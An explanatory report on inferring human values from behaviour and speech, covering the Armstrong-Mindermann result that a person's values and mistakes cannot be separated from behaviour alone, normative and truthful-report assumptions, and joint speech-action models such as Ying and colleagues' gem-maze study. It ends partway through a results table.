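# Comparing what people say with what they do to separate their values from their mistakes

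## Why can behaviour alone not show what a person values?

Preference inference means working out what people value from evidence about them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that attempt this for different reasons. Economists want to predict how people would respond to changes such as a lower tax on new cars. Computer scientists, who call the task inverse reinforcement learning, want machines that can do jobs whose goals are hard to write down, such as cleaning a table.

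Evidence of a person's values comes mostly from stated preferences, which the person reports in words or in a survey, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from the person's choices. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, find problems with both. People often don't say what they really want, and inferring what they want from their choices assumes a rationality that they often lack. One proposed remedy treats speech and choice as products of the same values and the same decision process, so that an observer can check each against the other. The argument for this remedy is that choices alone show little about what a person values.

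A dieter eats fruit at home and cake at parties. Perhaps she wants to be thin and gives in when someone offers her cake. Or perhaps she wants cake, and eating fruit is the mistake, a joyless habit she would drop if she thought about it clearly. Both explanations predict the same meals, so her behaviour alone can't show which meals were mistakes, or whether a friend who wants to help should hide the cake or offer her a slice.

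### Values, planners and policies

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this problem into a simple formalism. A reward function, R, is a numerical statement of what a person values: it gives every action in every situation a number between -1 and 1. A planner, p, is the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. It contains all of the person's skill at getting what they want, and also all of their biases, forgetfulness and weakness of will. A policy, π, is the full pattern of what the person does, or would do, in each situation. The three fit together as

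p(R) = π

A planner p takes a person's values, represented by a reward function R, and produces their behaviour, the policy π. Any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π is a decomposition of that policy. An observer sees at best π and wants to infer R.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. The dieter's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting to be thin, wanting cake, or wanting to own as many umbrellas as possible, if the planner is bad enough at pursuing that goal.

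Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call this proof trivial, but it shows where the difficulty lies. Behaviour puts no restriction on R until somebody restricts p. They compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is without a further premise.

There is a practical cost too. Call the regret of a course of action the gap between the value it achieves and the best value achievable. Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which the helper's regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. Since behaviour excludes no reward function, a helper who relies on behaviour alone cannot exclude that one. (One of the peer reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) thought that this part added little to Everitt's theorem, and that the paper's real novelty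 was its result about simplicity, described below.)

### Why more watching does not help

The obvious reply is to watch the dieter in more situations, such as when she is tired, when the cake is free, or when nobody is looking.

Much of the literature suggests that observing a person in more environments helps to identify what they value. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity of reward functions into two classes. Representational ambiguity, which they regard as superficial, arises because adding a constant to every reward, or doubling all of them, doesn't change which action is best. Experimental ambiguity arises because a single environment gives the person too few occasions to show what they care about. An observer who can choose the environments can eliminate experimental ambiguity, and the number of environments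 their algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations the reward function covers. Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that two sufficiently different environments are typically enough to determine the reward function up to a constant.

However, these results take the planner as given, assuming that the person chooses optimally, or optimally with some random noise of a known form. If the planner is also unknown, observing new situations no longer helps, because the policy already covers all situations. All decompositions of π make the same predictions about what the dieter does when tired, alone or offered free cake, so none of those observations can favour one decomposition over another. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, imagines an observer who has studied someone so thoroughly that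 they know the entire policy. Such an observer would learn nothing more by watching that person.

Even behaviour that seems to reveal a person's values can have more than one explanation. If the dieter starts walking home by a longer route that avoids the bakery, for example, she seems to want to be thin. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) tested a similar case. Subjects saw the path of someone who took a long way round to a vegetarian café instead of the short way past a doughnut shop. They had already seen two trips that suggested the walker liked the café, and they gave the highest ratings to the explanation that the walker was avoiding temptation. That is surely the sensible reading, but a fondness for long walks, which was also on the list of explanations, fits the path just as well. The detour is evidence of a struggle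 only to an observer who already believes something about how people deal with temptation. Similarly, a poker player's call looks the same whether the player is trying to win or to let an opponent win.

### Absurd explanations that fit perfectly

Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three decompositions that work for any policy but, unlike the rivals so far, do not describe a recognisable person. Here they are for the dieter, whose two options are fruit and cake and whose policy is to choose fruit at home and cake at parties.

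| Decomposition | Reward for the option she takes | Reward for the other option | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, no values | 0 | 0 | Fruit at home and cake at parties, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy planner, reward for doing what she does | 1 | 0 | The option with the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy planner, the same reward reversed | -1 | 0 | The option with the lower reward |

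Under the indifferent planner she values nothing, and the planner contains her whole pattern of eating as a fixed list of instructions. Under the greedy planner she is perfectly rational: what she wants is fruit-at-home-and-cake-at-parties, for its own sake, and she has never made a mistake in her life. Under the anti-greedy planner she detests every meal she chooses and infallibly picks the worse one. Each of these is a degenerate decomposition, meaning one that fits the behaviour perfectly but is absurd as an account of the person. (Which of them survive when her words count as evidence too is a separate question.)

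The third is a special case of a construction that works for any planner. For a planner p, let -p be the planner that does with a reward function whatever p would do with its negative. Then -p given -R behaves exactly as p does given R. Every decomposition (p, R) therefore has a counterpart, (-p, -R), that produces the same behaviour with exactly opposite values.

Suppose the dieter values fruit above cake everywhere, and her planner succeeds at home and fails at parties. In the mirror image, which is the second explanation from the beginning, she values cake above fruit, and her planner succeeds at parties and fails at home. That explanation is not especially strange for the dieter. It is strange for a person whose life goes mostly as they would like, because it implies that they want pain, poverty and loneliness and have failed for decades to get them.

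### Why simplicity does not remove them

Scientists often face silly hypotheses that fit all the data, and they usually dismiss them using Occam's razor. The formal version is a simplicity prior, a rule that gives explanations with shorter descriptions a higher starting probability. One might hope that someone who always wants the opposite of what they seek would take longer to describe than someone who seeks what they want and sometimes makes mistakes.

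Armstrong and Mindermann show that this hope fails, at least if one measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. One short instruction, "apply p to R", turns the simplest decomposition of the dieter's policy into the policy itself. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any of the three degenerate decompositions. For the greedy one, for instance, they are "give 1 to the action that the policy picks and 0 to the rest" and "choose the action with the highest number". The shortest program for each degenerate decomposition is therefore at most a few lines longer than the one for the simplest decomposition, so all three lie within a small constant of the minimum. Mirror images (p, R) and (-p, -R) are also of comparable complexity, because flipping two signs adds very little to a program's length.

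The proof assumes that the programming language is reasonable. An account's complexity depends on the language, and one could rig a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the true account of human values and every other account takes a million pages. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express the simple operations above (apply, negate, take the maximum) in short programs. That seems fair, although how short the programs must be is a matter of judgement.

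Changing the measure of simplicity may not help. Penalising running time as well as length does not rule out the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring a simple planner or a simple reward function does not help either, since the greedy decomposition has a simple planner and the indifferent one has a simple reward function. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three decompositions, but other odd ones could divide the complexity in whatever proportion the rule required. However, Rohin Shah cautions in an introductory note to Armstrong's post that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Shah considers it only suggestive about the complexity penalties that machine-learning practitioners actually use.

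The theorem proves that the degenerate decompositions lie near the minimum. It does not establish where the reasonable decomposition lies, the one that would match human judgements about the dieter's aims and lapses. A simplicity prior favours the absurd accounts over the reasonable one only if the reasonable one is a good deal longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but they label this a conjecture. Proving it would require a formal definition of "reasonable", and finding one would come close to solving the whole problem.

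Part of their argument is that human irrationality is very complicated. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to get all such details right. But this complexity doesn't settle much by itself, because the policy contains those details as well, and a decomposition could be enormous and still be the shortest way to generate the policy.

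Their better argument is that a reasonable decomposition contains information that the policy lacks. Such a decomposition implies how far the person fell short of their own values in every choice. In the degenerate decompositions, this shortfall is zero everywhere or the same constant everywhere. In the reasonable one, it varies from choice to choice in a complicated way, and if no short program can extract it from the policy, the reasonable decomposition must be longer to include it. One reason to think that no short program can is that people who look at the same behaviour reach different verdicts about it. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts, and subjects in experiments on risky choice disagreed about which answer was rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Picking out one verdict therefore takes information beyond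 the behaviour itself. Philosophers and economists have also looked for a simple procedure for a very long time without success.

The argument is plausible but well short of proven. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the submitted draft made a strong and unjustified assumption at this point, then found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

The mirror-image result does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable decomposition were the shortest of all, its exact opposite would be only slightly longer. A small gap can still matter, because under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, a gap of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one. But the theorem bounds only the size of the gap and does not establish which decomposition is shorter, so it cannot guarantee that the odds favour the reasonable one.

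### Normative assumptions

Separating a person's values from their mistakes therefore requires a normative assumption, which favours one decomposition over another although both predict the same behaviour. No amount of observation can supply this assumption. Such assumptions are common in everyday life. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing for them. People don't bother to state such a rule because nearly everyone shares it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share these assumptions because they constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes and often agree. Their theorems apply to human observers too, so the agreement must come from something other than the behaviour.

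Armstrong and a commenter on his post disagreed about how many of these assumptions an explicit method would need. The commenter suggested that a few obvious ones would do. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, which he thought ruled out the reward functions on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that excluding any particular absurd reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but that a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the true one. Adding enough examples to exclude them all would in effect mean writing out the right answer by hand. The commenter was unpersuaded, and thought that each such test removes a large share of the harmful candidates. Neither had a worked-out list of constraints, so the disagreement remains unresolved. However, making the sandwich is evidence of what the commenter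 wanted only if people generally choose what they prefer, which is itself a normative assumption.

In practice, researchers usually use a version of that assumption called noisy rationality, in which a person chooses better options more often, but not always. In the standard form, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of β times the option's value, where β is the person's rationality level. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. If cake is worth one unit more to them than fruit, they choose the cake about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3. As β grows without limit, this probability approaches 100%.

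With β above zero, this excludes the mirror image, since someone who reliably picks the worse option is not noisily rational at any level. It still allows some silly explanations. Rawat and Rust point out that the model will always fit perfectly if the reward for each action is set to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This is a smoother version of the greedy planner's trick. Here, at least, a second environment helps, because the planner is fixed.

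The more serious defect is that people's errors are systematic rather than random. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that noisy rationality cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally, and Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Under noisy rationality, a person who wanted to quit would smoke only occasionally, so daily smoking implies a desire to smoke.

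Evans and colleagues also measured how much inferred preferences depend on assumptions about how an agent plans. In one example, an agent visits the doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. A model that treats the agent's mistakes as random noise infers a preference for doughnuts. When the model allowed for the possibility that the agent overweights immediate pleasures, and so gives in to nearby temptations, the inferred probability that the agent preferred the café was 0.59.

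## Does adding speech remove the ambiguity?

An observer who cannot tell from someone's route whether they prefer the doughnut shop or the vegetarian café could ask them. The answer usually settles the question, but only if the observer already believes something about how people's answers relate to what they want.

### Words are behaviour too

Speech is an action, so the dieter's policy includes her remarks once the observer starts listening to her. She eats the cake at the party, and on the way home she says, "I wish I hadn't eaten that." Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds whatever the actions are, so her words and deeds together are just as compatible with her wanting cake, or umbrellas, as her deeds alone were.

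The degenerate decompositions also fit speech. The indifferent planner's fixed list of instructions now includes her sentences. Under the greedy planner, she says "I wish I hadn't eaten that" on the way home because she wants to make those sounds for their own sake, as she might hum a tune.

Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences* that the result still applies when the observer adds psychology papers, Wikipedia and human fiction to a person's behaviour. One of the simplest explanations is that the person is always rational and that all the writing consists of "speech acts", which people produce for some purpose and don't mean literally, like a dishonest politician's speech. Adding the policies of every other human being doesn't help either. An algorithm with no grasp of what a preference is could read a paper on human motivation and learn only that somebody wrote it. Armstrong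 hopes that a few labelled examples of preferences and biases would let the algorithm start treating such texts as information, but the labels are themselves normative assumptions.

In *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), Shah also counts both speech and actions as human behaviour. He suggests adding an assumption that inferences from the two should mostly agree, with rules for the cases where they don't. At the time he knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts, but he was optimistic about his suggestion.

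### The sword and the iPhone

In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, with a 50% chance of each. The recipient says "I'm happy with my gift" after getting the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" after getting the iPhone.

The recipient's reward function is a sum of four terms. Each has a weight, which can be negative:

- α is the extra value of getting the sword rather than the iPhone.
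- β is the extra value of saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- γ is a further value of saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" if the gift was the sword.
- δ is the same further value if the gift was the iPhone.

In this set-up, the two sentences are just noises the recipient can make, with no meaning of their own. The parameters β, γ and δ describe how much the recipient likes making one rather than the other. For instance, a recipient with a very large β would say "happy" about anything.

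Armstrong allows only two planners, a fully rational one that picks whatever has the higher reward and a fully anti-rational one that picks whatever has the lower. After the sword, saying "happy" is worth β + γ more than saying "unhappy". After the iPhone, it is worth β + δ more. A rational recipient therefore talks in the way described if β + γ is at least zero and β + δ is at most zero, or in one line:

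γ ≥ -β ≥ δ

For an anti-rational recipient the inequalities reverse:

γ ≤ -β ≤ δ

If β = 0, for example, a rational recipient could have γ = 1 and δ = -1, and an anti-rational one could have γ = -1 and δ = 1.

The weight α appears in neither line. The recipient did not choose the gift, and the sentences are only noises, so the behaviour contains no information about which gift the recipient prefers. The same behaviour could come from a rational person who loves iPhones and enjoys pretending otherwise.

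Adding the normative assumption that expressions of regret carry true information about a person's reward lets us infer from the recipient's regret about the iPhone that α ≥ 0, meaning that they value the sword at least as much. This narrows the possible rewards, but it doesn't change the two lines of inequalities, so both planners remain possible. The recipient may be a rational person who wants the sword and wants to say so. Or they may be an anti-rational person who wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but fails at lying and always tells the truth.

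The difference between these two people hardly matters to someone choosing next year's present, since both want a sword, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether to trust the recipient's other choices.

In a sequel, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), Armstrong asks why an observer should consider only regret instead of everything people say about their values. But people lie, mislead and misjudge themselves. A database of statements labelled as lies or half-truths would not solve this, because the labels are themselves human statements, and the labellers can also be wrong or dishonest.

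### Adding a choice

Armstrong then lets the recipient act to raise or lower the chance of getting the sword. Someone who tries to get it and then claims to have wanted it looks rational, while someone who tries to avoid it and then makes the same claim looks anti-rational. The derivation below, which is original to this report, uses signs to list every explanation and see which ones remain.

Let *a* be + if the person prefers the sword and - if they prefer the iPhone. Let *h* be the sign of the honesty motive, the part of a speaker's reward that depends on whether they report their values correctly. It is + if they want to report them correctly and - if they want to mislead. Assume a shared planner, one planner with one level of competence that produces both utterances and choices. Let *s* be its sign, + if it picks the better option and - if it picks the worse.

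The person seeks the sword if

*a·s* = +

because they either want it and plan well, or don't want it and plan badly. The sentence "I want the sword" appeals to them if *a·h* = +, since it is then either a truth that they want to tell or a falsehood that they want to spread. They actually say it if

*a·h·s* = +

| Prefers (*a*) | Wants to report (*h*) | Planner (*s*) | Seeks | Says they want | Is the report true? |
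|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword (+) | Correctly (+) | Competent (+) | Sword | Sword | Yes |
| Sword (+) | Correctly (+) | Anti-rational (-) | iPhone | iPhone | No |
| Sword (+) | Incorrectly (-) | Competent (+) | Sword | iPhone | No |
| Sword (+) | Incorrectly (-) | Anti-rational (-) | iPhone | Sword | Yes |
| iPhone (-) | Correctly (+) | Competent (+) | iPhone | iPhone | Yes |
| iPhone (-) | Correctly (+) | Anti-rational (-) | Sword | Sword | No |
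| iPhone (-) | Incorrectly (-) | Competent (+) | iPhone | Sword | No |
| iPhone (-) | Incorrectly (-) | Anti-rational (-) | Sword | iPhone | Yes |

Suppose the person seeks the sword and says "I want the sword". Only two of the eight cases fit, (+, +, +) and (-, +, -). The first is an honest, competent person who wants the sword. The second wants the iPhone, seeks the sword by mistake, and tries to say they want the iPhone but always names the wrong object.

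In both cases *h* is +, because *a·s* and *a·h·s* are both + and differ only by the factor *h*. Given a shared planner, then, agreement between words and deeds shows that the speaker means to be honest, but not which way their values point.

The surviving pair is the earlier mirror image, extended to speech. Reversing a person's preferences also reverses which sentence about those preferences is true, so the mirrored person still wants to say true things but fails, as they fail at everything else. Shah's requirement that speech and action agree therefore cannot decide the matter alone, because an observer who takes every word and deed to mean its opposite will also find that they agree.

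A commenter on Shah's post doubted that there is any real difference between these two people. He imagined two business owners, one trying to make a profit and the other trying to make a loss but always doing the reverse of what would achieve it. He did not expect to be able to tell them apart, and he suspected that there was no relevant difference. Shah replied that he would conclude such a story was false, since he has a strong prior belief that people pursue what they want. That belief is sensible, but he could not have observed that it is true. The difference also matters in practice when somebody wants to help, because one of the two people who seek the sword would be delighted to receive an iPhone.

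### Honest intentions and true reports

To exclude the mirror image, the observer has to assume that the report is true, which in the notation above is *h·s* = +. A report is true if the speaker wants to report correctly and succeeds, or wants to mislead and fails. In the mirror image *h·s* is -, so only the competent person who wants the sword is left. Assuming that the speaker is sincere would not help, because *h* is + for both the competent person and the mirror image.

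People often confuse the two assumptions, perhaps because honest people are usually right about what they value, but philosophers who write about lying distinguish them. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (*Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, 2008) explains that a statement is truthful if the speaker believes it, so a truthful statement may be false. A person who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, isn't lying even if no such weapons exist. The truthful-report assumption is that what a person says about their values is true, at least in stated conditions. It therefore requires the speaker to know what they value and manage to say it, as well as to speak in good faith.

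A lie detector would not help, at least not directly, because it detects an intention to mislead, and neither remaining explanation involves one. In *Using lying to detect human values* (2018), Armstrong proposes training an AI system to recognise lies about facts and then applying it to statements about values. A commenter objected that most people he had seen claiming values they obviously lacked were not lying, but believed they were kind or loved animals and failed to notice how much of their own behaviour contradicted this.

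Still, Armstrong's proposal rests on an assumption that can do more than detect lies. He assumes that lying about values resembles lying about facts, and observers can check facts. Suppose it is raining, and the person who seeks the sword says that it is raining. If their planner is competent, they wanted to tell the truth about the weather. If it is anti-rational, they wanted to say that it was dry, and failed. So in the mirror image the person wants to mislead people about the weather but wants to inform them correctly about presents. An observer who assumes that the same honesty motive covers both subjects can exclude this combination, and then only the competent person who wants the sword remains. (This step, too, is an original derivation.)

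The rain example does not refute the theorem. The hypothesis that a person has one honesty motive when talking about the weather and the opposite motive when talking about presents predicts exactly the same behaviour, and only the added assumption counts against it. But that assumption is weaker and more natural than the assumption that everything people say about their values is true.

### One planner or two

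So far, a single planner has produced both the words and the actions. This simplifies the analysis, but someone could easily be good at getting things and bad at talking about them, or the reverse. Armstrong notes that once the recipient makes two kinds of decision, the observer has to consider planners that are rational about getting the sword and anti-rational about expressing preferences.

If acting and speaking have separate planners, each with its own sign, there are sixteen combinations. Observing that the person seeks the sword rules out eight, and hearing them say "I want the sword" rules out four more, leaving four.

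| Prefers | Acting planner | Wants to report | Speaking planner | Is the report true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Competent | Correctly | Competent | Yes |
| Sword | Competent | Incorrectly | Anti-rational | Yes |
| iPhone | Anti-rational | Correctly | Anti-rational | No |
| iPhone | Anti-rational | Incorrectly | Competent | No |

Agreement no longer shows that the speaker means to be honest. The last row describes a skilled liar who wants everyone to believe they want the sword, and who keeps going after it by mistake.

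The truthful-report assumption rules out both people who want the iPhone. This determines the person's value and the sign of the acting planner, which is most of what an observer wanted to know. It doesn't rule out the failed liar, who wants the sword, gets it competently, and tries but fails to hide wanting it.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives a fictional example of a failed liar, from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner is asked where his comrade is hiding. He believes the comrade is with his cousins, so he names the cemetery to mislead his captors, but the comrade happens to be there. A listener who knew only that the statement was true would have learned nothing about the prisoner's intentions.

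Sartre's prisoner fails once, by accident, whereas the liar in the table fails systematically. The logician Raymond Smullyan describes a closer parallel in *A puzzle of identical twins*. One twin has only true beliefs and always tells the truth. The other has only false beliefs and always lies, so his two faults cancel out. Both answer yes when asked whether two plus two is four. The question "Are you the accurate truth-teller?" still tells them apart. The truthful twin says yes. The liar wrongly believes that he is, so he lies and says no. The question works because "you" refers to a different man each time, so the twins are answering different questions.

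A similar question works on the failed liar. An observer can ask the person who wants the sword, "Do you mean to tell me the truth?" An honest, competent speaker says yes. A failed liar tries to lie by saying yes but mistakenly says no, which is the truth. So a person who says yes is not a failed liar, provided that failed liars fail at this lie too. Without that proviso, the person could still be someone who botches every lie about presents but lies perfectly about their own honesty. Smullyan's question therefore still relies on the truthful-report assumption, extended to one more sentence.

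Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences*, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. He argued that a person has the same preferences and beliefs when acting and when approving, but uses a different planner to select each response, so any difference between actions and approvals must come from bias. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their choices than in the preferences they state. He expected a learner with both sources to need fewer labelled examples of bias, but still some.

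If a person seeks the sword but says "I want the iPhone", the signs of the acting planner, the honesty motive and the speaking planner must multiply to a negative, so either one or all three are negative. The mismatch between action and speech is evidence of a mistake or a lie, but it does not show which signs are negative.

### What a shared planner adds

If we go back to assuming a single planner for both speech and action, we rule out the failed liar, because that explanation needs one planner that works and another that doesn't. We can also apply what we conclude about the person's competence to decisions they have never talked about.

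Suppose the person who wants the sword always takes the stairs and has never mentioned stairs or lifts. They may like stairs and plan well, or like lifts and plan badly. If a separate planner handles the choice between stairs and lifts, a true statement about swords is irrelevant. But if the same planner handles both choices, we already know from the statement about swords that it is competent, so the person must prefer the stairs. This inference only needs a single planner for all actions, even if speech has a separate one. If speech shares that planner too, competence in speaking is also evidence about competence in acting.

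No observation can prove that a person has one planner rather than two, but a simplicity prior favours one. Describing the person as a failed liar requires a second planner, or a rule that reverses the first one whenever the person speaks, and either makes the description longer. Armstrong adds that repetition helps. Someone who has told the truth about twenty presents, and gone after the right one each time, might have a planner that reverses itself at the twenty-first, but describing that exception also takes extra bits.

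Simplicity failed before because the mirror image, which reverses everything at once, is simple to describe. The truthful-report assumption has excluded it, and the remaining rivals reverse only part of the person. Their descriptions must specify which part, so simplicity should now count against them. The advantage may be modest, since "reverse all speech" is a fairly short rule. Armstrong also warns that this advantage shrinks if regret is sincere only in some contexts, because the assumption about regret then needs a complicated description of its own.

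In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well conclusions about how an agent plans carry over from one task to another. They simulated agents moving through small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisy version. The researchers trained a neural network to infer both how each agent planned and what it valued. They then measured how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would obtain by pursuing the inferred values.

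They assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way in similar mazes, but they point out that this assumption alone does not rule out the mirror image. When the network had to learn the planner and the values together, with neither known values nor a starting planner, the inferred values yielded on average 2.6% of the maximum reward. The figure was 89.5% when the network first learned the planner from mazes where the agent's values were given, then used that planner to infer values in new mazes. Starting the network with a near-optimal planner gave 86.4%.

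Much as the theorem would lead one to expect, the network without an anchor predicted agents' behaviour best of the three, even though the values it inferred were almost worthless. In mazes with rearranged walls, it correctly predicted about 72% of the moves of the agent that planned perfectly, compared with 62% for the network that had known values to learn from and 64% for the one that started near-optimal.

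If a person truthfully reports their values, an observer can see how they plan in the decisions that the report covers, as the network could when it was given the agent's values. The experiment suggests that this knowledge of planning can transfer to other decisions, but its conditions were generous. The network was given the agent's values in 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, and nobody comments on seven-eighths of their decisions. The near-optimal start, which assumes that people are roughly competent, worked nearly as well without any reports, so true reports are not the only possible way to separate values from planning.

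Shah and colleagues call the sharing assumption very strong even for different physical tasks, because people probably have rules of thumb, and hence biases, that are specific to each kind of task. Speaking and acting surely differ more than two mazes do. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives a related reason for doubt. Demonstrating a task may be much harder than giving other feedback on it, so the amount of noise should differ too. The paper reports that fitting a separate rationality level to real data for each type of feedback led to significantly better inferences than using a default value, and that overestimating people's rationality could be very damaging.

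This is a good objection to giving speech and action the same rationality level, but a much weaker one to giving them the same sign. Someone may choose presents well 60% of the time and describe their preferences correctly 95% of the time, and both planners still have the sign +. To exclude the failed liar, we need only assume that nobody is competent in one activity and anti-rational in the other.

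### Which degenerate decompositions survive

The mirror image fails if the observer assumes that reports are true. The three degenerate decompositions fare differently, and the dieter is the easiest case to test them on. Suppose she says "I'd rather have the fruit" both at home and at parties, and it is true each time.

| What she does | Indifferent planner, no values | Greedy planner, reward for doing what she does | Anti-greedy planner, the same reward reversed |
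|---|---|---|---|
| Eats fruit at home | Contradicts her report | Fits her report | Contradicts her report |
| Eats cake at parties | Contradicts her report | Contradicts her report | Fits her report |

A true report of any preference rules out zero reward. If she valued nothing, she would have no preference for the fruit or anything else.

The greedy reading is much harder to exclude. It implies that she always prefers what she chooses, so a true report contradicts it only where the report also contradicts what she did. At home, she eats fruit and says she would rather have fruit, which is consistent with the greedy reading. Her remark at the party refutes it because it conflicts with what she chose there. If someone's stated preferences always matched their choices, no number of true reports of this kind could refute the greedy reading.

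More detailed reports could remove more of the ambiguity. If she truthfully said that fruit gives her no pleasure and that she eats it only for her health, she would be denying that she values eating fruit for its own sake, which would count against the greedy reading even at home. But the observer would need to trust her about why she wants things as well as about which things she wants.

The anti-greedy reading implies the reverse, that she never prefers what she chooses, so it fits the party case but not the one at home. To exclude both readings, the observer needs at least one true report that agrees with a deed and at least one that conflicts with a deed. The observer can't exclude the greedy reading if the person never admits to a mistake, or the anti-greedy reading if the person regrets everything.

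Even then, a closely related decomposition remains possible. It pairs the indifferent planner, which produces her eating and talking whatever the rewards, with a reward function that ranks fruit above cake. Her reports are now true, and her behaviour fits perfectly. On this account she values fruit, but her values don't influence anything she does, and the observer can assign her any preferences about things she hasn't mentioned. No true report about fruit or cake can exclude this account. A shared planner can, but only if the observer also requires it to respond to rewards, as the planners with a sign do.

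If the shared planner has a single fixed sign, that requirement rules out the sensible explanation of the dieter's behaviour along with the absurd ones. The sensible explanation is that she values fruit everywhere and eats it at home but fails to at parties. Given those values, a planner whose sign is always + would have her eat fruit at parties, and one whose sign is always - would have her eat cake at home. To keep this explanation, the observer needs a planner that usually picks the better option but sometimes fails.

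## How are joint models of speech and action built?

Researchers who build joint models of speech and action start with a noisily rational planner, which usually picks the better option but sometimes fails. They model how a person with a given goal would act and what the person would say, then work backwards from the observed words and actions to the goals that make them likely. This is called inverse planning.

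### One plan behind the words and the deeds

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) built a model of this kind for a team of two in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*. A human and a robot share a maze with four gems of different colours, and the team's goal is for the human to pick up a particular one. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens one door of its own colour. The robot may not pick up gems, but it can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors. At the start, the human may give an instruction, such as "Can you pass me the blue key?" An observer must infer from the moves and any instruction which gem is the goal.

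The model has four steps:

1. The team has a goal, g. Before any evidence comes in, all four gems are equally probable.
2. The team forms a joint plan, π, for reaching g. The plan is a policy in the sense used so far: in every situation it gives each possible move a probability, and moves on cheaper routes to the gem get higher probabilities.
3. The human says something, u, about the plan. A program follows the plan along its best route and keeps only the actions that the robot needs to hear about, such as unlocking a door. GPT-3, an early language model, then supplies the probability that someone asking for those actions would use exactly these words.
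4. The human and the robot take actions, a, with the probabilities that the same plan gives them.

The observer's conclusion follows from Bayes' rule:

P(g | u, a) ∝ P(g) · P(u | π_g) · P(a | π_g)

Here π_g is the plan for goal g, and ∝ means "proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for each of the four gems, then scales the results so they add up to one.

In this model, the human tells the robot about a plan the two already share, which is odd. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the shared plan as a shortcut. A full model would have to track what the robot believes about the human's goal, what the human expects the robot to conclude from an instruction, and so on. An observer who treats the team as a single mind avoids this. Ying and colleagues also think it plausible that members of a real team reason this way, by asking what "we" must want.

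The third step links words to goals. GPT-3 receives seven examples, each pairing actions written in code with an English request, and uses them to assign probabilities to new sentences. The joint model also assumes that the human is describing the real plan, so it can't account for a speaker who names the wrong key on purpose.

### A small update

Suppose there are only two gems, a blue one behind one locked door and a red one behind two. The human says "Can you open the door for me?" and steps left, towards the blue gem. Someone who needed two doors opened would more naturally have said "doors", so let the sentence have a probability of 0.06 if the human plans to get the blue gem and 0.02 if the human plans to get the red one. For either goal, let the better step be worth one unit more than the worse one. At a rationality level of 1, the human steps left with probability 0.73 if the goal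 is the blue gem and 0.27 if it is the red one.

| | Blue gem | Red gem |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the sentence under the plan | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the step left under the plan | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Product | 0.0219 | 0.0027 |
| Probability after the evidence | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The sentence alone would have raised the probability of the blue gem to 75%, and the step alone to 73%. Together they raise it to 89%. The sentence is evidence because it is three times as probable under one plan as under the other. Its probability of 0.06 is small because any exact sentence is improbable, and that doesn't affect the result. If the human had stepped right instead, the two pieces of evidence would have nearly cancelled, leaving the blue gem at 53%.

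### How closely the model matched people

Ying and colleagues made 20 animated scenes in six mazes and wrote an instruction for each. They recruited 120 people in the United States, half of whom saw the scenes with the instructions and half without. Each person watched ten scenes. Each scene paused at four or five points, where the viewer selected every gem they thought likely to be the goal.

The correlation between the model's probabilities and people's average judgements was 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. When the researchers compared the judgements of people who had read the instructions with a version of the model that did not use them, the correlation fell to 0.87. It was still high mostly because a team's moves eventually reveal its goal. The average probability given to the true goal shows that the instructions helped early on.

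| | First judgement | Middle judgement | Last judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
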